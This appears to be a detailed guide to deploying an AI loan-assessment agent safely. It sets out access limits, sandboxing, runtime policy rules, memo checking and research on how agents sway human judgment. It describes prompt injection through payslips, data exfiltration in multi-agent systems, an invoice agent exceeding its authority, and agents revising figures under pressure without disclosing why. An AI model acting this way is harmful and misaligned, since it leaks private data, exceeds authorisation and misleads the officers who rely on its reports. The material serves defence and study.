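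With an identity in place, the bank can issue credentials for one case at a time. When an officer opens an application, the bank's systems create a token for that application and exchange it for narrower tokens, each valid for one system for a few minutes. Someone who steals one of these gets a single applicant's file, whereas a token for the whole file store would expose that week's 1,000 applications and those of every earlier customer. The harness should hold the tokens and attach them to requests, so that they never appear in the text the model reads and the model cannot disclose them.

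A database view, which is a stored query that presents only selected rows and columns, can limit what the agent reads. The lending view would show the income, debts and requested loan for one application and omit anything the assessment does not need, such as card numbers. The agent's account should not have permission to write to the view, so that even a malicious query cannot change the data. The agent needs a separate folder for its memos, where it can add drafts but cannot overwrite or delete earlier ones.

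The bank then lists the tools the agent may use and the network addresses it may contact, and blocks everything else. It needs both lists because a permitted tool might connect to an unexpected address. OpenAI warns that approving a service does not mean approving every action it offers. A connector that only reads data today may gain a function that writes data in the supplier's next update, so new functions should stay blocked until their owner has reviewed them. The agent can also use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

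The lending agent writes short programs to calculate repayments. On an ordinary office computer, these programs could bypass the earlier limits. They need to run in a sandbox, an isolated temporary machine with no internet connection, no stored passwords and only the documents for the current case. The harness does not provide one by default. The PocketOS agent would not have found a stray token if it had worked in a sandbox like this.

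Limits on steps, request rate and spending reduce the damage an agent can do by repeating an action. If a typical file takes 20 steps, a cap of 60 leaves room for complicated files and stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. A cap on requests per minute keeps a faulty agent from slowing the file store for other users, and a daily budget limits the bill. These limits would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent did the damage with a single destructive request.

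Finally, the bank must be able to withdraw access at once. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A token the agent already has may still work after the agent stops, and cancelling a token does not halt work already under way. Short token lifetimes help because a ten-minute token soon expires even if nobody cancels it. Memos the agent wrote before the shutdown also remain in the officers' queues, and officers will keep signing them unless the bank marks them as suspect. The bank should rehearse all these steps before launch, including while the agent's owner is away.

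These limits make the agent less convenient to use. OpenAI cautions that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. A loan officer whose agent keeps refusing to open a payslip might paste it into a public chatbot, where none of the bank's limits apply. When the agent refuses, it should therefore tell the officer which limit applied and who can grant an exception.

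### Why read-only access is not harmless

An agent with read-only access to the web can still send data out, even though it can't alter anything. To fetch a page, it must send an address, and it can put an applicant's name and salary in that address, where the website's owner can read them. OpenAI makes the broader point that reading a confidential record may not change any system, but nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

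Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

If an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that makes it collect private data and send it away. When a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks the user before booking anything and cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself.

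The lending agent has the first two properties, since applicants supply the payslips and the file is private, so it must give up the third, as the authority statement already requires. The rule does allow a one-way change during a session. For example, an agent could research an industry on the open web, then permanently lose its connection before opening the applicant's file. What it read might still mislead it, but it could no longer send anything out.

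Suppose a payslip contains hidden text that the lending agent's model treats as an instruction. The table shows what happens to that instruction at each control.

| What the hidden text directs the agent to do | Control that stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file to an outsider | No tool for sending; a short list of network addresses | A web link in the memo could carry data out if an officer clicks it, so memos should be plain text |
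| Collect other customers' records | Credentials and a data view for one case | The agent can read only this applicant's file |
| Change a record or issue the loan | A read-only account; only an officer can sign | The memo may falsely report that the change happened |
| Look for passwords and run harmful code | An isolated environment with no stored credentials | Some wasted computing time |
| Keep working without end | Caps on steps and spending | An officer has to process the file by hand |
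| Report a higher income, omit a debt, recommend approval | None of these | A flawed memo reaches the officer |

The last row is probably what a dishonest applicant wants most, since other customers' records are of little use in getting a loan. The agent can produce the memo using only permitted actions, which are reading the file, calculating and writing a draft. A forged payslip can overstate income but can't remove a debt from the credit report, whereas a hidden instruction can lead the agent to leave that debt out of its memo. The controls limit the harm to one recommendation, which checks on the memo and the officer's review must then catch.

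Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's response, which it ranks among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. That ranking suits an email assistant better than a lending agent, because the bank uses the lending agent for its response. Meta bases the rule on reasoning about how attacks work and gives no test results for it.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

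Suppose the bank later wants the agent to email applicants who have forgotten to include a payslip. The agent would then need permission to read private records and to send email. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they would allow the agent to leak a credit report. Ordinary access control cannot separate the safe use from the dangerous one, because it checks each request without considering earlier ones. The bank could ban email and give up the new function, or it could make permission to send depend on what the agent has already read.

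Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function that software evaluates before every action:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Access control is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action. For the bank's email, the rule could be:

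> π = 1 if *s*\* sends a message outside the bank, *P* includes a read of confidential data, and *P* includes no human approval of this exact message. Otherwise π = 0.

On one file, the agent checks the list of documents received, finds that May's payslip is missing and proposes sending a standard reminder. It has read nothing confidential, so the message goes out. On another file, the agent opens the credit report before proposing the same reminder. The rule returns 1, and the software pauses the agent until an officer has read the message. Once the officer approves it, the approval becomes part of the path and the rule returns 0.

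Requiring approval "of this exact message" is stricter than the rule in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, which requires only some earlier human approval. Under that rule, an officer who approved one harmless reminder would also have cleared every later message on the file.

The rule can also produce a graduated score. If the bank rates data from 0 to 4 and the credit report is a 3, any message the agent sends after reading it scores 0.75. The bank chooses the scores at which the software pauses or blocks the agent. The software only needs to track a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the approvals given and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history at each step.

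The shared record matters when an organisation has several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with one agent on its advisory side and another on its trading side, where a rule bars the two sides from sharing information about pending deals. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only software that can follow both can detect that information about the deal may have passed between them.

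Scores become harder to interpret when several rules apply to one action. The formula for combining them is

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten rules each return 0.1, *v* is about 0.65, so the software may block an action even though no single rule gave it a high score. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the rules are independent, which is unlikely when all ten are applied to the same email. The scores also can't yet be treated as probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled records of real violations to calibrate them, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. They expect most useful rules to give a plain yes or no, and the bank would find those easier to defend to an auditor.

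Checking the rules probably takes little computing power compared with running a language model, although *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains no measurements. The demand on staff time is likely to be greater, because somebody has to label the data by sensitivity and officers have to answer the requests for approval. If the email rule pauses 50 of the 1,000 files and each approval takes two minutes, the officers lose under two of the 100 hours they have for checking memos. If it pauses every file, they lose 33 hours. Before enforcing a new rule, the bank can run it for a few weeks and count how often it would have intervened. The agent must stop whenever the rule-checking software fails, so the bank also needs a way to process loans without the agent.

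Two of the three authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds such software. They concede that a rule binds an agent only if every action must pass through the check, and that a long script that counts as one step can hide many actions. In Kyvvu's product, agents call the checking software before each step, so a buyer should find out whether an agent could skip the call.

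### Keeping planted text away from tool calls

A rule over the sequence intervenes after planted text has misled the model. Other defences try to keep that text from influencing which tools the agent uses. The simplest is a filter that inspects incoming documents and blocks suspicious ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter.

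CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent instead. One model receives the user's request but not the documents, and writes a short program that fixes which tools will run and in what order. A second model reads the documents and extracts values from them, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Text hidden in a payslip can change the value the second model extracts for income, but it can't add a step that emails the file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, again fixing the plan before any model reads the screen.

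The protection can fail when several such agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent a summary to a colleague. A coordinating agent placed the summary inside its instructions to the sender. Text planted in the database therefore reached the sender as a trusted instruction, and the sender also emailed the data to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

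Peters-Gill and colleagues then measured attacks on five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no such defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. They measured lost usefulness on a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

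| Defence | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, one model (*AutoDojo*) | 0.0% for fixed attacks, 8.2% for adaptive ones | Completion falls from 89.5% to 54.4% |
| CaMeL on each agent, five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Falls from 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer completed |
| Multi-CaMeL, same models | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer |
| Rule of Two (Meta) | Not measured | The agent gives up one of three abilities, or waits for approval |

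These rows come from different models and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The averages also combine very different results for older and newer models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A bank with a recent model would have lost usefulness for very little gain in measured security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to their target. CaMeL is valuable more for its design, which should hold against attacks that nobody has tried, provided the software tracks every value correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software still misses some indirect dependencies.

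Most of the lost usefulness comes from fixing the plan in advance. When a document shows that the agent needs one more step, CaMeL cannot add it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original CaMeL achieved comparable task performance on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark in this field. But Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so the benchmark seldom tests this weakness. They want agents to be able to replan, with a second model approving each change from a short, structured description and never seeing the raw documents. That would recover some usefulness, but it would give planted text another possible way to influence the plan.

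*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that with another design, which restricts the agent to permitted workflows, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, even adaptive ones. That result assumes ideal policies for each task. The bank would have to write its own policies, and mistakes in them could let an attack through or block useful work.

The lending agent loses little by following a fixed plan on the regular-salary files that a workflow could also handle. For the applicant who changed employer in March, the plan would have to cover in advance the need for the new contract. If it doesn't, the software should stop and pass the file to an officer.

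Neither type of file is safe from false values. A lending program would contain one branch that recommends approval and another that recommends refusal, and a false income figure can trigger the wrong branch without adding a forbidden step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of their guarantee. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that defences holding the success rate of planted instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7% still let false data mislead agents in up to 50% of attempts. The bank can use CaMeL's labels to print beside each figure in the memo whether it came from the applicant, the employer or the credit bureau. An officer with six minutes would then know which figures depend on the applicant's word alone.

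## Checking the advice before a person sees it

The access limits on the lending agent cannot stop it from writing a memo that omits a debt or overstates an income, but software can test the draft before it reaches an officer. The software can compare the memo with the file, redo the arithmetic, apply the bank's rules, run the agent again or send the memo to another model for criticism. A draft that fails goes back to the agent, or on to the officer with the problem flagged and explained.

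Suppose that in one week these checks flag 28 of the 40 wrong memos and 172 of the 960 sound ones.

| | Wrong memos | Sound memos | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 172 | 200 | 14% |
| Not flagged | 12 | 788 | 800 | 1.5% |
| All | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

The checks catch 70% of wrong memos and wrongly flag 18% of sound ones. About six in seven flagged memos are sound, because the bank has 24 sound memos for every wrong one. Unflagged memos are less likely to be wrong than the average memo, but 12 of them are still wrong, so officers can't treat a missing flag as clearance. If the bank could cut false alarms from 172 to 48 without losing any catches, 37% of flagged memos would be wrong, and officers would have a much better reason to read each one closely.

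### Comparing the memo with the file

The bank can require the agent to write each key fact as a separate claim with a reference, such as "Net pay is €2,400 a month (May payslip, line 12)". Ordinary software then opens the payslip, confirms that line 12 exists and compares the number. A language model has to judge whether the cited passage supports a claim in prose, such as "the applicant has a permanent contract".

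*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes an instruction for judging whether sources support a claim. The checking model receives one claim and the source passages, and labels the claim supported, partial, contradicted or lacking sufficient material. It must preserve dates, conditions and denominators, and ignore any instructions inside the sources. If a source supports only one component of a claim, the label is partial. For example, if the claim in the memo is that the applicant has worked for her employer since March on a permanent contract, a payslip may confirm the employer but not the type of contract.

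Checking that a reference exists is much easier than checking that it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer research questions with citations to web pages. Among the strongest commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Longer searches lowered the share of supported claims. When GPT-5.4 could make two tool calls, its sources supported 79% of its claims; with a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

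Those percentages depend heavily on the method. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have produced some of the failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports support rates of 78% to 94% from an earlier benchmark. Neither set of figures comes from agents that cite a bank's internal files, but a check that only confirms that the reference opens would still pass many unsupported claims.

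The checking model also needs the source itself. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three models the same claims with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a model flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a checking model that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for a missing source. The researchers work for Hosho, an AI company, and many of their numerical predictions failed, but this result is large and has an obvious explanation, since a model can't detect that a memo contradicts a payslip if it hasn't been given the payslip.

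The checker may not need the whole file. In one experiment, a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% of the errors found with the full source. The bank should have independent search software choose those passages, because the agent may pick the line that supports its claim and leave out the next line, which contradicts it.

Comparing the memo with the file cannot expose a forged payslip, because the forgery supports the inflated income. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that no current benchmark tests the full chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. The comparison also misses omissions, because every claim in the memo may be true even if the agent has left out a debt. To find a missing debt, software has to check that each debt in the credit report appears in the memo.

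### Fixed rules and recalculated figures

Searching the memo for each debt in the credit report is a fixed rule, which ordinary software can apply without a language model. The bank could write several more:

- The file contains every required document, and the names and dates on them match the application.
- Any search that returned nothing appears at the top of the memo.
- A recommendation to refuse cites a lending rule, the figure that breaks it, and a ground for refusal that the law and the bank's policy permit.

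Such rules give the same result every time, and an auditor can read them. They detect only the problems that somebody anticipated. The refusal rule can confirm that the stated reason is permitted and true of the applicant, but the agent may still have reacted to something else in the file, such as her neighbourhood.

Recalculation works in a similar way. Suppose an applicant repays €70 a week on a car loan and the memo counts this as €70 a month. Software that reads the amount and the frequency from the credit report will calculate 70 × 52 ÷ 12, or about €303 a month, and flag the difference. If the software takes its inputs from the agent instead, and the agent has labelled the debt "monthly", it will repeat the mistake. It will also get the applicant's income wrong if the agent has counted a one-off bonus as salary, even though its arithmetic is correct. The code should therefore take its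 inputs from the original records wherever it can.

### CredWise: keeping the language model away from the score

A more thorough remedy is to keep the language model from producing any important figures. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for credit decisions that takes this approach. A scoring model called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, estimates the probability of default from 18 facts about the borrower and the loan. A second step calibrates that estimate to match how often borrowers actually default. Another tool, SHAP, calculates how much each fact raised or lowered the score.

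Two controlled tools supply the remaining evidence. One retrieves relevant sections of the lending policy, and the other runs read-only queries on approved database tables and blocks anything else. An agent layer sends each question to the right component and assembles the results for a human reviewer, keeping the score, the policy text and the database results separate. The agent layer has no part in calculating the probability, and the policy text cannot change it.

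Tiwari used 1.35 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. He trained the scoring model on loans from 2007 to 2016, tuned it on those from 2017 and tested it on those from 2018. He tested the other components separately.

| Component | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 56,311 loans from 2018 | It flagged 65% of the loans that defaulted; 26% of flagged loans defaulted |
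| Policy search | 28 questions about a nine-section policy | The right section came first for 93% of questions and in the top five for all |
| Database tool | 6 queries | All correct |
| Routing of requests | 45 requests | 43 correct |
| Complete evidence package | 1 applicant | All expected parts present |

The score separates better risks from worse ones. Of the 22,091 loans it flagged, 26% defaulted, compared with 9% of the 34,220 it did not flag. But it missed 3,118 defaults, and a memo calling a flagged applicant a "predicted default" would be wrong about three times in four. Calibration improved the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.2157 to 0.1273. Predicting the average default rate for every borrower would have scored about 0.1327, so Tiwari calls the calibrated probabilities only modestly better than this.

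The data cover only loans that Lending Club issued, so they contain no information about people it wrongly refused. Tiwari also excluded loans that had been neither fully repaid nor written off, which probably gives loans that ended early too much weight in the 2018 test. The interest rate influenced the model's predictions most. Lenders usually set that rate partly from their own view of the risk, so some of the model's accuracy may come from the judgment of Lending Club's staff. Tiwari compared results across some groups of borrowers but doesn't claim to have tested fairness.

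The tests of the tools were small and included no loan officers, so the study cannot show whether the evidence package improves decisions. The study is useful to the bank mainly for its design, which lets an officer trace each figure to the component that produced it. The design also prevents the language model from changing a score, though a hallucination can still garble the explanation.

### Running the agent again

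The bank can run the agent several times on the same file and compare the memos. This detects errors that occur in only some runs, but not errors that the agent makes every time. If the agent misreads a particular file in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that three runs disagree is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³, or 63%. Software should compare the figures as well as the recommendations, because two runs can both recommend approval while relying on different incomes.

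Each run should start afresh, without the earlier memo. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of software code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each. A second review in the same session was the only condition that did significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

### Asking a second model

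A different model might notice errors that the first one keeps making. Song gave the same 150 planted errors to a fresh session of Claude, which found 56, and to GPT-5.4, which found 64. They found partly different errors, so together they caught 85, while two Claude reviews together caught 64. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

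The models also tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that Claude had missed. People often estimate the benefit of a second check by multiplying the two failure rates, which overstates the benefit when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that each of two checks at the bank misses 30% of errors. If they fail independently, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, or 3.6 of the 40 wrong memos each week. If the second check misses 80% of what the first one missed, 24% (0.3 × 0.8) get past both, or 9.6 memos. The second check then catches 2.4 extra errors a week instead of 8.4.

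It will also raise false alarms. If each of the two checks independently flags 172 sound memos, officers will receive about 313 sound memos with flags.

Several experiments suggest that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using another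 kind of software may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and language models made many of the same mistakes.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, found that three leading models made mostly different errors when checking whether work met written requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. That might still be more than chance, since two models that each made random errors on 20% of items would share about 11% of their combined errors. The overlap varies by task, so the bank should measure it by giving both checks the same memos with known errors and counting how many of the first check's misses the second catches.

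Adding more checks of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model in which each error has its own probability *α* of passing a check. Obvious errors have a low *α*, while others pass almost every time. The share of errors that passes *k* checks is the average of *α*ᵏ across all errors. The errors that remain after the first check are disproportionately those with a high *α*, so the next check catches a smaller share of them.

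In Han's worked example, a single check misses 30% of errors, and two checks' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. At that miss rate, five independent checks would leave the bank with about one wrong memo every ten weeks, but five checks with that correlation would leave about two every week. Han chose the correlation for illustration and tested the theory only on synthetic data. The theory also implies that repeating a check never helps with an error that no check of that kind can detect. For example, checks that only compare the memo with the payslip can't detect a forged payslip, so its *α* is 1 for all of them.

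Han recommends making checks less alike, for instance by using different sources of evidence. The bank could compare the payslip with salary payments into the applicant's account. This needs only simple software and could expose a forgery that five language models had accepted.

The second model's objections need checking too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), every model asked to review a flawed claim produced some criticism. A researcher read 100 of these reviews and found that 56 raised concerns but missed the flaw. The sample was deliberately spread across models and subjects, so 56% is not a general error rate. The result still shows why the bank should make the second model identify the exact claim and the passage that contradicts it, and should count an error as caught only when the objection is correct.

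### What happens when someone challenges the agent

Sending an incorrect objection back to the agent can make the memo worse. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a model that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the system received only a request to revise, the share rose to 87%, and with an accurate list of failures, it rose to 90%.

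Human reviewers can have a similar effect. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested what happens when somebody disagrees with an agent without giving a reason. Twelve model settings from four model families played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. Each agent estimated a reserve, such as the money the company should set aside for customers who won't pay. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The agent saw management's explanation either alone or with three supporting documents.

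After the agent gave its estimate, Wang sent it a message saying that someone thought the figure was too high or too low and asking it to reconsider, without further information. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). In some messages, the partner also hinted at a promotion or the CFO hinted at a job. As a control, Wang sent a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. He analysed 9,050 responses.

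The partner's challenge moved the average estimate significantly more than the neutral request did in nine of the twelve settings. The colleague and the outside reviewer each did so in seven, though the colleague's count falls to three after correcting for the number of tests. The table gives the average movement for five of the settings, as a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. A positive number means the estimate moved away from the company's figure, towards a larger and more cautious reserve.

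| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |

The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards caution, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in whichever direction the partner pushed. Most settings resisted the CFO, who had an interest in the result. Compared with irrelevant remarks of similar length, hints of a promotion or a job made the agents less willing to revise, reducing movement by 5.8 points on average, and much more likely to refer the matter to a manager. Wang cautions that the hints also praised the agent, which may explain part of the reduction.

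A loan officer who questions a memo is more like the partner or the colleague than the CFO. If she writes "I think you've put the income too high" and the agent lowers it, she learns very little, because the agent might just as easily have raised it if she had said it was too low. The revised figure then looks like independent analysis when it reflects her own doubt. In Wang's experiment, agents that changed their estimates usually recalculated them from the case materials and seldom mentioned the challenger, so their final explanations left out the reason for the change.

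Wang therefore recommends that an agent revise its judgment only when it receives new evidence, and that organisations log every challenge. He proposes telling the agent to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, but he has not tested this instruction. At the bank, the officer could ask which document supports the income figure, or point to a payslip missing from the memo. She could also ask for the best case against the recommendation without revealing her own view. The bank should test its chosen model with challenges in both directions, because if the agent becomes more cautious but never less when challenged, routine checks could lead to more refusals.

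The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far the agents' estimates moved, not how accurate they were. It used one fictional client and a single challenge each time, and the agents had no tools. Wang did not test the effect of a challenger supplying documents. He did find that agents that had supporting documents from the start gave estimates closer to the company's figure, and the difference was significant in eleven of the twelve settings, so evidence does affect their judgments.

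### Letting the agent decline to recommend

If the memo format offers only "approve" and "refuse", the agent has to choose one even when the file supports neither. The bank should add a third option, "no recommendation", with a list of what is missing or in conflict. Software can impose this result when a required document is absent, repeated runs disagree or no record supports the income. The agent can also choose it for problems that no rule covers. Wang let his agents refer a case to a manager. GPT-6 Astra did so in every trial in which the CFO hinted at a job, but in none in which the CFO added only an irrelevant remark.

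This option helps only when the agent or the software has noticed a problem. If an agent misreads a payslip and nothing flags the error, it will make its recommendation as usual. Declining can also be a mistake. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages did not give enough information, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A checking model missed the error in three attempts when it saw only the reply, but caught it when given the passages. The bank should therefore check the agent's reasons for declining against the file, just as it checks the claims in a memo.

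Every file without a recommendation needs a full assessment by an officer. If the agent declined 100 files at random, it would avoid only about four of its 40 errors. If it declined the 100 hardest files, and would have made 15 errors on them, the other 900 memos would contain 25 errors, or 2.8%. To see which case is closer to the truth, the bank can have the agent write recommendations for the declined files in shadow mode and count the errors afterwards.

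## How an agent's advice changes human decisions

A loan officer reads each memo after the software checks and decides on the loan. Each week, twelve of the memos that the checks don't flag are still wrong. Many of the sound ones depend on choices that could reasonably have gone the other way, such as whether to count two years of steady overtime as income. An officer who adopts the agent's position on such a choice is deferring to the agent, whether or not she has thought the matter through. Her deference counts as automation bias only when the evidence is against the agent. Experiments have given people both wrong advice and advice that was one of two reasonable views, but only the experiments with wrong advice can show automation bias.

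### A trial with professional analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial for Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, estimated how much the service raised productivity, and recommended whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's threshold for extending it was a gain of about 3% to 4%. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

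The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each participant and choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. An instruction hidden from participants directed the agent to argue honestly for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The agent's lean was random, so it was unrelated to what participants already believed. Participants who ignored the agent would have matched its lean about half the time, but on average participants matched it 86% of the time. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* (OBOZ.UA) gives the figure for each choice.

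| Choice | The two options | Matched the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences between farms, or comparing their changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

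These choices can decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 3%. The gain clears the threshold when measured per hectare, but per unit of cost it is 1.05 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%, and falls short. Both calculations are correct. The weighting also involves a value judgment, because counting every farm equally gives a smallholder as much influence on the result as a large estate. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of the person who makes them, but in the trial they depended mostly on the coin.

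Comparing the two groups that the coin created shows the size of the effect more clearly. If 86% of participants choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the lean has moved the share by 72 percentage points, which is also the trial's main estimate. The p-value is below 0.001, so a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials if the lean had no effect.

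Some participants had chosen an option before the agent argued for one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% is a baseline for how often people change their minds for their own reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 percentage points.

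### The final recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour one of the two recommendations, but this had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The main estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the conventional limit of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 before adjustment for participants' characteristics, and says that both values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double both values, putting them above 0.05.

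Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. It appeared to do so in an additional 23% of cases, but this result was also uncertain (p = 0.110).

By this stage the analysts had a number and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the number. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result needs to be replicated with new participants. If it is, an organisation that looks only for pressure on the final decision will miss most of the agent's influence.

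At the bank, whether to count overtime is one of these earlier choices. If the memo leaves overtime out of the applicant's income, the repayments may exceed the bank's limit, and the officer will correctly conclude that she has to refuse the loan.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had those who gave it more credit. According to Mediafax, analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest.

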